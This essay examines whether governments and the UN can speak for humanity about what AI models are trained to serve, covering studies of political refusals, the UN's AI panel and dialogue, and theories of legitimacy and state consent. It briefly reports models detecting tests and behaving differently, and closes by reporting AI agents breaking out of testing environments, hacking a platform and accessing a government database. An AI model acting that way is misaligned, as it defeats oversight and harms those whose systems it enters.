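# Whether States and the United Nations Can Speak for Humanity about AI

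## What it means for states to speak for humanity about AI

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI systems, and people almost everywhere use them. Many who write about AI policy think these systems should serve humanity as a whole. Humanity has no spokesman, so somebody has to say on its behalf what it wants. National governments are the obvious candidates. They already speak for their populations on trade, war and the climate, and nearly all of them belong to the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. People disagree about whether governments have the right to speak for everyone about AI, and whether they are able to.

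Governments disagree about whether an AI model should help, refuse or change the subject when a user asks for help writing a statement that criticises a government or organising a lawful petition against one of its policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, while the US constitution leaves the federal government little room to impose similar rules.

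Models also differ in which political requests they refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, in matched sets that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Four US-developed models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on running a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels instead when the city was Chinese. The Chinese-developed models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government but involved no organising. This doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused the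 gap, since the developers also differ in their training data and safety choices, and the US-developed models also refused more requests about China, though by a much smaller margin. Some models show little difference between topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten complied almost as often as they did on harmless topics, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance fell from 96% to 18%.

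At present, each developer decides which restrictions to place on its models for its own users. A government can regulate services on its territory, but models cross borders. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) goes wherever anyone copies them. A user in Kenya or Brazil may therefore be subject to a restriction that neither they nor their government had any part in choosing.

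### Principal, interpreter and alignment target

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies these terms to AI and concludes that a system can be aligned only relative to a particular principal, and that a model that suits one principal may badly fail another. For this question, the principal is the person or group whose interests an AI system should serve. In the petition case, the user, the developer, the government and the people living under that government are all possible principals.

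LaCroix doubts that humanity can be a principal, because the more people one counts, the fewer preferences they all share, and those that remain (justice, fairness, welfare) are too general to guide a machine. This argument works against defining "human values" as whatever all humans agree on. It has less force against proposals to reach a common position by voting or bargaining, since neither requires prior agreement. But it shows that a principal as large as humanity needs somebody to fill in the detail.

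That somebody is the interpreter, who has the authority to say what the principal's interests are when they are unclear or disputed. An individual user can usually be both principal and interpreter, since a model in doubt can ask the user. A small child cannot interpret their own interests, so a guardian does, but the child remains the principal. People who say that states can speak for humanity are proposing states as its interpreter. Humanity would still be the beneficiary, although an interpreter with strong interests of its own may begin to act as if it were the principal.

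The alignment target is a separate concept, meaning the values, goals or instructions that developers train a system to follow. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. These can differ in a single case. The user's instruction is to draft the petition, but the user's interest may lie in staying out of prison, and the values at stake might be free expression or public order, depending on whom one asks. Großmann also separates the problem of choosing a target from that of finding out what people want, and adds that the target changes over time, partly because using AI changes people's opinions. A vote among governments might settle the choice of target, but it would not by itself show what people want.

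Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have suggested getting around disagreement about values by aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair. The objection is sound, but the proposal still helps, because people who will never agree about the petition might agree about how to decide. Diplomacy already has procedures for deciding, and much of the case for states rests on them.

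### Three powers over AI

Discussions of global AI governance often fail to distinguish three powers that one or more governments might exercise. The first is to limit how people may use AI, for example by banning some kind of autonomous weapon. The second is to endorse a statement of values, such as that AI should be fair and respect human rights. The third is to decide what developers train a model to serve, and only this power sets an alignment target.

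*How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that pretraining teaches a model to predict text and gives it no particular goal beyond that. The company then gives the model tasks, rewarding outputs that follow instructions, ethical guidelines and the company's own directives, and penalising harmful or offensive ones. The model generalises from many such examples to some set of broad values, which the company hopes are the ones it intended. Whoever chooses the guidelines and examples has the power to decide which values the model is trained towards.

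For now, companies hold it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Its core is the Chain of Command, a set of rules for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The document also contains commitments about what OpenAI intends its training to achieve. An earlier version, presented in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, did not rule out any topic of conversation in itself, only serious harm to the user or others. That comes close to answering the petition question, and a private company decided it for users in many countries.

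States have so far worked mainly with limits on use and statements of values, but the distinction between a limit and a target is not strict. China's content rules restrict what a service may produce, but a developer can comply by changing the model itself. Liu and colleagues describe developers as intermediaries who turn the state's categories into working boundaries, and developers still decide much of where those boundaries fall. Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that the authorities left much criticism standing and most strictly censored content that could bring people together to act, so models that refuse 42% of plain criticism are applying a different standard.

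A text about AI policy does not give a model a training target until someone with access to the training decides how to apply it. Delegates from Beijing and Washington could support, with equal sincerity, a General Assembly resolution requiring AI to respect both human rights and public order. A developer who wanted to follow it would still have to decide whether a petition counts as exercising a right or threatening public order, what the model should do when a user's request conflicts with local law, which sample answers to reward, and how to check that the model had learned the intended behavior.

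### How states decide together

The rules for joint decisions start with the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty. Its preamble opens in the name of "we the peoples" but ends with "our respective Governments" meeting in San Francisco and agreeing to the Charter. The articles that follow are likewise based on governments. The UN's members are states, and under Article 2 they are equal in sovereignty.

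Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population. A simple majority decides most questions, but recommendations on peace and security, budget decisions and the admission of members need two thirds. Abstentions and absences are not counted. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but it can usually only make recommendations. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the exceptions, including the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission or suspension of members, all of which concern the running of the organisation. Each government would decide whether to carry out an Assembly resolution on AI.

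Most General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote. Members presume a draft will pass this way unless a delegation asks for a vote, according to a 2017 handbook on the Assembly from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, by Brazys and Panke, counted 3,510 resolutions over about a decade from 1999 and found only 994 occasions on which disagreement over a resolution or a paragraph led to a vote. This kind of consensus differs from unanimity, in which every state present votes the same way. A government that dislikes a non-binding text loses little by keeping quiet, so the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law is too generous in treating the absence of opposition as a sign that everyone is in favour.

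A state that objects in the General Assembly can only force a vote, which it may lose. Some other meetings require strict consensus, meaning a text passes only if no participant formally objects. The leading example in AI is the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single state can block an agreement.

The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every member on matters of substance. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the Charter the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Before using coercive powers, such as cutting off trade or communications,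 the Council must also find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could perhaps make such a finding about a dangerous AI system, but it would be a stretch to make one about how politely a model treats people who make requests of it.

Finally, states can conclude a treaty. Under the principle of state consent, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Even the UN Charter works this way, since Article 4 opens membership to peace-loving states that accept its obligations. A country that is home to a leading AI developer could decline to join a treaty on alignment targets, and the treaty would then not apply to that developer through its own government.

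### From the ministry to the meeting room

Before a delegate tells the UN that a country supports some wording on AI, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister issues credentials identifying who may speak for the country. Approval is normally a formality, although, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, another member state sometimes challenges a delegation whose legitimacy is in doubt.

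A country's position generally comes from its capital. Diplomats at its mission, or embassy to the UN, act on instructions and report back, according to *Building Strategic Relationships*, the health coalition NCD Alliance's advice for campaigners who hope to influence them. Authority runs up through the ministries to the head of state. On the petition question, a foreign ministry might consult the ministries for justice, policing and technology before sending instructions to New York. The Swiss handbook gives the example of an invented resolution in praise of chocolate, on which several delegations reserve their position until they have asked their health ministries. Delegates may accept a paragraph "ad referendum", meaning in principle and subject to final approval from their capital. Once they have a complete draft, the chair can put it under a silence procedure, in which the text counts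 as agreed if no government objects by a deadline.

Delegates to the United Nations do not always receive instructions from their governments. Brazys and Panke, who drew on more than 60 interviews with diplomats in New York, found that ministries in small and poor countries often lack the staff to form a view on every issue. Their delegates then stay away from the vote or decide for themselves. One diplomat remarked that "sometimes delegates here write their own instructions". A vote recorded as a country's position may therefore be one delegate's own judgement.

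### Three tests and four positions

Any candidate for interpreter faces three tests. One is who authorised the speaker, and to speak for whom. A delegate with valid credentials has the authority of a government. That government may or may not have the authority of its own people, and no foreigner appointed it.

Voting records give some reason to doubt that what states say reflects their people's interests. Brazys and Panke studied resolutions that come before the Assembly repeatedly, and estimated that a country with an income of around $150 a head has an 18.5% chance of changing its vote from one occasion to the next, nearly seven times the figure for the richest countries. It is hard to believe that the interests of poor populations change so much faster. Some of the shifts may have a good reason, because matching resolutions by title, as the study did, doesn't catch every change in wording,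 but thin staffing and pressure from aid donors probably explain a fair number.

Another test is whether the speaker can decide, meaning that those who train AI models must follow its answer. A candidate can pass one of these tests and fail another. OpenAI decides what its models should do about petitions, but it has no mandate from the world's public. A careful opinion survey might track what that public wants, but no one who trains AI models would have to follow the results.

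There are four competing positions on who should speak for humanity about AI. Supporters of the United Nations hold that it is the nearest thing humanity has to a voice, since almost every state has a seat in it and in 2026 it acquired a Scientific Panel on AI and held its first Global Dialogue on the subject. Defenders of national sovereignty hold that a government may speak only for its own country. Others hold that a few capable states should act on behalf of the rest, because a decision among all states would come too late or not at all. A fourth group holds that humanity consists of people, who should be represented directly rather than through governments.

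## The case for the United Nations as the voice of humanity

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that for the first time "every country has a seat". He closed by picturing 193 nations stepping through an open door together, though at least thirty member states had sent nobody. The case for the UN holds despite these absences because it rests on which countries are missing from other forums.

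At the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He said that a few companies in a few countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. Someone in Senegal or Bolivia can't vote for the board of OpenAI or for the US Congress. If she objects to how a model treats her, her own government is the obvious body to take up her complaint abroad, and at the UN it is formally equal to the United States and China.

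The Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), lists other forums: the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies, the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI summits that the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have hosted. A country without an AI industry may join such meetings, but it often needs an invitation. Brookings, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, recounts that France brought Kenya, Egypt, Brazil, India and South Korea into its summit discussions in 2026. Kenya needs no such invitation at the UN because it is a member.

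The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, has pressed this point hardest. When the General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025, Iraq's delegate asked on the bloc's behalf for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He added that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, which included help in building AI skills and infrastructure. Delegates with no technical staff at home have little to base their votes on. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, said in Geneva that taking part effectively requires much more than being in the room.

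China also spoke in its own name in February 2026, when its delegate urged the UN's new scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's companies build some of the world's leading models, so it hardly needs the UN to be heard on AI. Its support is therefore weaker evidence than the Group of 77's that the arrangement serves those left out of other forums.

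Some people who hold this view want more than a hearing. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the other co-chair, wanted Geneva to be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments agreed the UN Charter in 1945, and IT-Online quotes him as hoping to turn AI into a "global public good". Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, answered doubts about the UN's mandate by pointing to the Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the UN has no authority to discuss AI, but it doesn't show that the members' joint conclusions represent humanity's view.

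### What the General Assembly set up

UN members agreed to create both AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian member does not speak for Brazil. They must come from at least 20 countries, because no more than two may share a nationality. The UN Secretary-General proposes the whole list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The Inquirer reported that Secretary-General Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026)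 lists scientists from the United States and China, but also from Senegal and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote. Supporters can claim 98% of the votes for or against, though sceptics can reply that the states in favour made up only 61% of the membership.

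The lower figure probably understates the Panel's support. Small missions often miss votes, as Brazys and Panke found, and a state that owes the UN two full years of dues can lose its vote. Delegates also had to vote on the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who, according to Ukraine's delegate, manages a leading state-owned bank. No government had asked for a vote on the resolution itself six months earlier, although this is only weak evidence of support.

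The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics. The Global Network Initiative, in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, interprets the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an effort to shift influence away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. In the session for governments, each member state had three minutes to speak (heads of state and government had five) before the microphone switched off. If all 163 delegations had used their three minutes, the speeches would have filled more than eight hours.

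Neither body can make rules. The Panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue ends in a summary that its co-chairs write. The resolution confines both to non-military AI and gives neither its own budget or any right to see a company's models or documents. The Assembly may reconsider their terms at its session beginning in September 2027. Of the three powers over AI (limiting its use, endorsing values and choosing what developers train a model to serve), the Dialogue can at most help bring about an endorsement of values. It fails the test of being able to decide, because developers don't have to follow anything delegates say there.

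The Dialogue in Geneva had no procedure for making a collective call. When a reporter asked at a press conference whether it would produce a joint statement, López pointed to the co-chairs' summary (United Nations, *Media stakeout*, 2026). Yet the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), reported that the Dialogue itself had called for such a system, when in fact many individual speakers had.

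### What the Panel and the co-chairs reported

Ressa says the Panel's seven working groups wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, and a first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Many of the preliminary findings support the complaint about exclusion. AI systems serve only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages well, although at least 1,000 more already have the foundations AI would need. Ressa gave an example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients that their intravenous antibiotics were insecticides. The research has the same gaps as the technology, since most evidence on AI's economic effects comes from rich countries, large firms and English-speaking settings.

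The Panel's findings on safety were blunt, although its 40 members had to agree on them. Bengio told delegates that nobody yet knows a technical way to ensure that AI systems follow their instructions, social norms or the law. Advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and outside checks depend largely on what developers choose to reveal. The Panel was more cautious about employment. It did not predict mass unemployment, and it cited both evidence of falling employment among young American workers in exposed occupations and Danish evidence of almost no effect.

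Bengio then called the current path "seriously dangerous", but presented this as his own opinion. The Panel's mandate is limited to describing the evidence, and Ressa told ministers that it was up to them to decide what to do with it. The Panel can inform whoever interprets humanity's interests, but it has not asked to interpret them itself.

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries gain the capacity to use it as well as access to it. The second is that large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and will take sustained investment to close. The third is that respect for human rights, particularly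 the protection of children, matters at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that governing AI is too big a job for any one government, company or institution, and that the UN is unusually well placed to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government has voted on them. Few delegates would likely object to the points about promise, gaps and children, but the point about the UN is partly an argument for the forum that produced it. A developer could not determine from any of the four points how a model should respond to a request for help with a petition.

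### Legitimacy without a world democracy

An obvious objection to giving such bodies more authority is that the world's people never elected them, and many of the governments involved never won a free election either. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane give the best answer I know of in the literature on international institutions, though the UN's defenders won't like parts of it.

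Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. If an institution is legitimate, people subject to its rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Legitimacy is different from a widespread belief that the institution has this right, and from justice. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, so if everyone supported only institutions that were fully just by their own standards, few would get enough support to work.

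They reject the idea that the consent of states makes an institution legitimate, because many governments violate their own people's rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Eritrea, for instance, has held no national election since independence, so its consent would add nothing, however much Tigrinya speakers have at stake. The consent of democracies counts for more but isn't enough, because weak democracies often can't realistically stay out, voters have little control over distant officials, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They don't demand a world democracy either, because they see no global public that habitually debates its common affairs, and a federation built from existing states would include all the undemocratic ones.

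On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a decision is not legitimate just because 193 states have seats, which is a problem for anyone who defends the UN on the basis of its membership. Membership does give weak states a reason to value the UN, since powerful states generally threaten them more by acting outside institutions than by dominating them from within. But the UN's AI bodies have to earn legitimacy in other ways, and Buchanan and Keohane treat most of their criteria for legitimacy as matters of degree.

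Buchanan and Keohane begin with a strong presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. The European Union welcomed the Panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea and others joined, and the United Kingdom gave it qualified support. The United States is the main exception. Buchanan and Keohane allow for a few democracies staying out, and note that Switzerland joined the UN only in 2002. But Switzerland's absence did much less damage than the absence of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The Assembly's coming review of both bodies at least resembles the periodic renewal of consent that Buchanan and Keohane suggest.

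For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in serious injustice, chiefly violations of the least controversial human rights. Their short list of these rights covers physical security, subsistence and liberty, which includes at least freedom from slavery and forced occupations. A two-day meeting and a panel that writes reports easily meet this standard because they have so little power to hurt anyone. The standard would be low even for a stronger body. A future UN agency that told developers to make their models refuse all help with petitions would not clearly violate any right on the list. Buchanan and Keohane expect the standard to rise as agreement on human rights grows, but they think an institution can be legitimate before that happens.

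An institution must also provide a comparative benefit, meaning that people could not get the benefit without it and that no feasible alternative would be much better. The UN's AI bodies offer a hearing to governments that other forums leave out, and an assessment of the evidence that no single government or company controls. Guterres reported that more than 20 member states had nominated centres for a network to build AI skills, and he promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI. Kenya may benefit a good deal from all this, while the United States gains much less because it has a place in nearly every other forum.

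Institutional integrity means that an institution acts as its own rules and goals require. Buchanan and Keohane take some of their worst examples from the UN, including the Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The AI bodies have followed their instructions so far. The Panel reported in time for Geneva, and the co-chairs delivered their summary two months later. The bodies are weakest on conflicts of interest. Candidates for the Panel must disclose them, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders have little evidence for judging a complaint like Ukraine's.

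Outsiders can rarely check all this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane add what they call epistemic virtues. An institution should produce reliable information, give those who hold it to account the information they need to judge it, and let critics beyond that group challenge its goals and even whom it answers to. The Panel exists to do the first of these. The UN has published the written submissions to the Dialogue and transcripts of its sessions, but it chose the Panel's members largely out of public view, and the British delegate had to urge them to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Buchanan and Keohane also observe that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Resolution 79/325 invites companies and foundations to fund the AI bodies, and sensibly requires these contributions to be public.

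The last requirement is that independent groups outside the institution gather information about it, interpret it and use it to press for changes. More than 1,000 organisations from industry, research and civil society took part in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so many groups could do this. But Buchanan and Keohane worry mainly about institutions that hide things from outsiders, and in AI the UN is itself an outsider. Ressa told the companies that they hold "far more that no one outside your walls can see". Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The Panel is in the mechanic's position, since the companies decide how much it can inspect.

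On balance the two bodies do fairly well by this standard, but they were always likely to, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that issue rules and penalize violations, and the Panel and the Dialogue do neither. A right to rule also differs from a right to speak for someone. The World Trade Organization could meet every criterion without anyone supposing that it expresses humanity's wishes about trade. A UN body that met them all would deserve compliance with its rules on AI, but its supporters would still have to show that those rules reflected what people want.

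### The lowest common denominator

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder, and that the great challenge is to get all countries to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The September summary supports this argument.

Tammsaar replied at the opening that the aim is "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", to find areas of agreement and to lay foundations for later cooperation. López added practical work, such as a voluntary platform where governments and organisations can present existing projects and find partners. This is a fair defence of the Dialogue as a forum, since governments that don't understand why they disagree are unlikely to negotiate well, and two days of short speeches could hardly have settled much. It is a weaker defence of the UN as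 humanity's interpreter, because an interpreter has to give an answer when people disagree. If the UN only describes their differences, the developer still has to choose.

Ressa also defended the Panel's consensus as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This works well for scientific findings. If 40 experts of many nationalities agree that nobody can yet guarantee a model's obedience, that is harder for a government to deny, and a government that fears worse can still act on its fears. It works less well for agreed rules, because a company that meets the common minimum can present it as all that the world has asked for.

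Baerbock told reporters that countries need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree, because alliances across regions have often moved first on climate and human rights. She cited India's response to Grok, a chatbot that could alter photographs to undress women and girls. She said the feature disappeared soon after India made clear that the app could not operate there with it. The example shows that a government can change what an AI product does, but India had a market of more than a billion people and did not need the General Assembly. Saint Kitts and Nevis could not have done the same, which is a large part of why small states want the UN to matter.

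The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". A summary in the co-chairs' own words will no longer be enough. If the resulting text is no more definite than the one from September, Tammsaar's reply will be much harder to repeat.

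## The case that each government speaks only for its own country

People who think each government speaks only for its own country would not mind a vague text from New York in May 2027. They hold that no authority stands above states, so nobody can make a commitment on behalf of humanity. In their view, Kenya's government can accept a rule on AI for Kenyans but not for Brazilians. If all 193 members of the UN accepted the same rule, it would cover nearly everyone on earth, but through 193 separate decisions. A government that stayed out would have no obligation to the others under the rule.

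The law of treaties already works roughly this way. Whether it should is a separate question, and the philosophers who defend state consent do so on terms many governments would reject.

### The American objection

The United States matters most among the governments that take this position, because so many leading developers are based there. When its delegate asked for a vote on the UN's Scientific Panel in February 2026, she objected "with sovereignty in mind". According to the United Nations, she wanted the organization to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel can only write reports, so her objection makes more sense as a fear of what might follow the Panel.

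Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, openly expressed that fear in the Security Council in September. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) contrasts this remark with China's opposite position. Kratsios also did not see worries about control as a reason to pause AI's development, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a Turkish news report, he told the other delegations that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and that the delegations should do the same for their own peoples.

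President Trump had rejected "globalist" control of AI the day before and promised to keep racing for the lead (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). These statements mix two arguments. The first is that a people should make its own laws, a principle that any country can adopt and that Kenya could one day use against Washington. The second is that the United States should stay ahead of China, which gives Americans, and perhaps their allies, but not Kenyans, a reason to want the UN kept out.

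### From one voice to many

American diplomats talked very differently in March 2024, when the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, without a vote (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, said all 193 members had "spoken in one voice" (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024). She wanted them to act as "one united global community" that would govern AI rather than let AI govern it (Besheer, *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems*, 2024). That December the United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, after Britain convened one in 2023 (Security Council Report,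 *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

After the presidency changed hands, Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts the speech with approval. A year later, Guterres said in a speech that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The American ambassador had earlier taken that line, but the American president was now in New York to oppose it.

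The change was more in rhetoric than in law. The 2024 resolution bound nobody, and Kratsios could have voted for it without giving up any American sovereignty. But the United States had changed its position on who may govern AI. Thomas-Greenfield and Kratsios both had full authority to speak for the country, and each spoke for the president who had sent them. The interests of more than 300 million Americans are unlikely to have reversed in eighteen months.

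A defender of sovereignty can answer that this is how representation should work, since Americans elected a new government and got a new policy. That is partly right, but a presidential election settles hundreds of questions at once, so its result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI treaties. Americans' elected representatives also disagree. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 House Democrats circulated a letter from Yassamin Ansari of Arizona imploring Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. Her request was roughly the opposite of the position Kratsios gave the Council nine days after the report appeared.

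The reversal weakens Thomas-Greenfield's claim more than it weakens his. If the resolution had expressed the voice of humanity, one election in one country should not have removed a large part of that voice. A treaty would have lasted better, because a state's consent to a treaty remains in force after a change of government, until a later government formally withdraws.

### Why a philosopher would start from state consent

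Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, reaches a similar place from premises that the White House would hardly recognise. He is a cosmopolitan, meaning that he thinks justice is ultimately owed to individual people wherever they live, and he hopes that states will in the long run shrink into the units of a larger federation. For now he defends something like a fair association of democratic states, which cooperate by agreement. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, writes about trade, but his argument is general:

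1. A legitimate way of making decisions creates duties to comply whatever the decision says. A promise to meet a friend for lunch does the same, since it creates a duty to turn up where there was none before.
2. People who live under such decisions should have some kind of equal say in them.
3. States are by far the most important means by which ordinary people can hold large-scale power to account. Voters can dismiss the government that instructs their UN delegates, but they can't dismiss the UN. Campaign groups help people to follow what goes on there, but governments take the decisions.
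4. So if people are to have a say in international rules, those rules need the consent of states.
5. That consent carries the people's say only if the state is highly representative of its people, and if the negotiations treated the parties as equals.

Christiano objects to majority voting, though it might look more democratic than requiring each state's consent. He argues that one vote per state ignores population size, and that any majority rule can force laws on a society that don't fit the courts, schools and welfare systems it has built up over centuries. In his example, if China and Vietnam made a treaty by a joint vote of their citizens, each person would count equally but Vietnam would lose control of its own laws. If the two countries' votes were weighted equally, individuals would no longer count equally and China's system would also be at risk. On the petition question, a majority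 in the General Assembly could tell American developers to make their models refuse requests that the US constitution largely prevents Congress from restricting. Requiring consent avoids this, because each society can work out how a new commitment fits its existing law before accepting it. Critics who want people represented directly think Christiano settles for too little, but he never treats states as valuable in themselves when he argues for consent.

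### Consent as an exception

The international lawyer Samantha Besson gives consent a smaller role. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, Besson (2016) denies that consent makes international law binding. Treaties bind states because of a rule that states must keep their treaties. That rule can't also rest on consent, or it would need another rule behind it, and so on without end. Consent doesn't justify obedience either, since one can consent to do wrong. Besson thinks the main justification is coordination. States disagree in good faith about trade, human rights or terrorism, and where they need to act together, a common rule is often better than none. International law can therefore have a claim on a state before that state has agreed to anything.

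Besson nevertheless defends state consent on democratic grounds. Within a country, citizens settle their disagreements by majority because they are equals with roughly equal stakes in the result. No world public of that kind exists yet, and she suspects that nobody should try to create one. States cannot take the place of citizens in a democracy of states either, because the equality that justifies democracy belongs to individuals. She therefore bases the case for consent on the equality people already have within their own democracies. If other countries could impose a rule on Estonia against the will of its elected government, Estonians would lose the equal say they have through that government. Requiring consent also gives small states a way to resist large ones.

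Besson concludes that when a democratic state refuses to consent to a rule, the rule stays valid and binds everyone else, but that state has no moral duty to follow it. No state can use this exception against basic rights, such as the right not to be tortured, and a state's consent must be free, fair and informed.

Christiano and Besson both think a government's word counts because its citizens back it. A government that its people cannot remove lacks that backing, so Christiano asks for highly representative states and Besson lets only democratic ones claim the exception. But Kratsios invited every government, democratic or not, to legislate for its own people. Restricting the claim to democracies answers much of Buchanan and Keohane's complaint that many governments have no legitimacy to pass on.

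Besson's account also has awkward results. Suppose that China and the United States both rejected an AI treaty that was otherwise legitimate. The treaty would bind China but not the United States, and no Chinese government would accept that. Somebody would also have to decide which states count as democratic. Besson points to minimum standards that have emerged from the practice of democratic states, but these leave much open to dispute, and she grants that democracy comes in degrees. The people of undemocratic countries fare worst. A dictator's refusal would no longer count as the refusal of someone living in Eritrea, which is a gain, but nobody else would speak for her, and the treaty would still bind her country.

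### Harms that nobody agreed to

On the day Kratsios spoke in the Security Council, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. In July, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Australians had not agreed to this access to their government's database, and they had no vote on the rules for how an American company builds and tests its agents.

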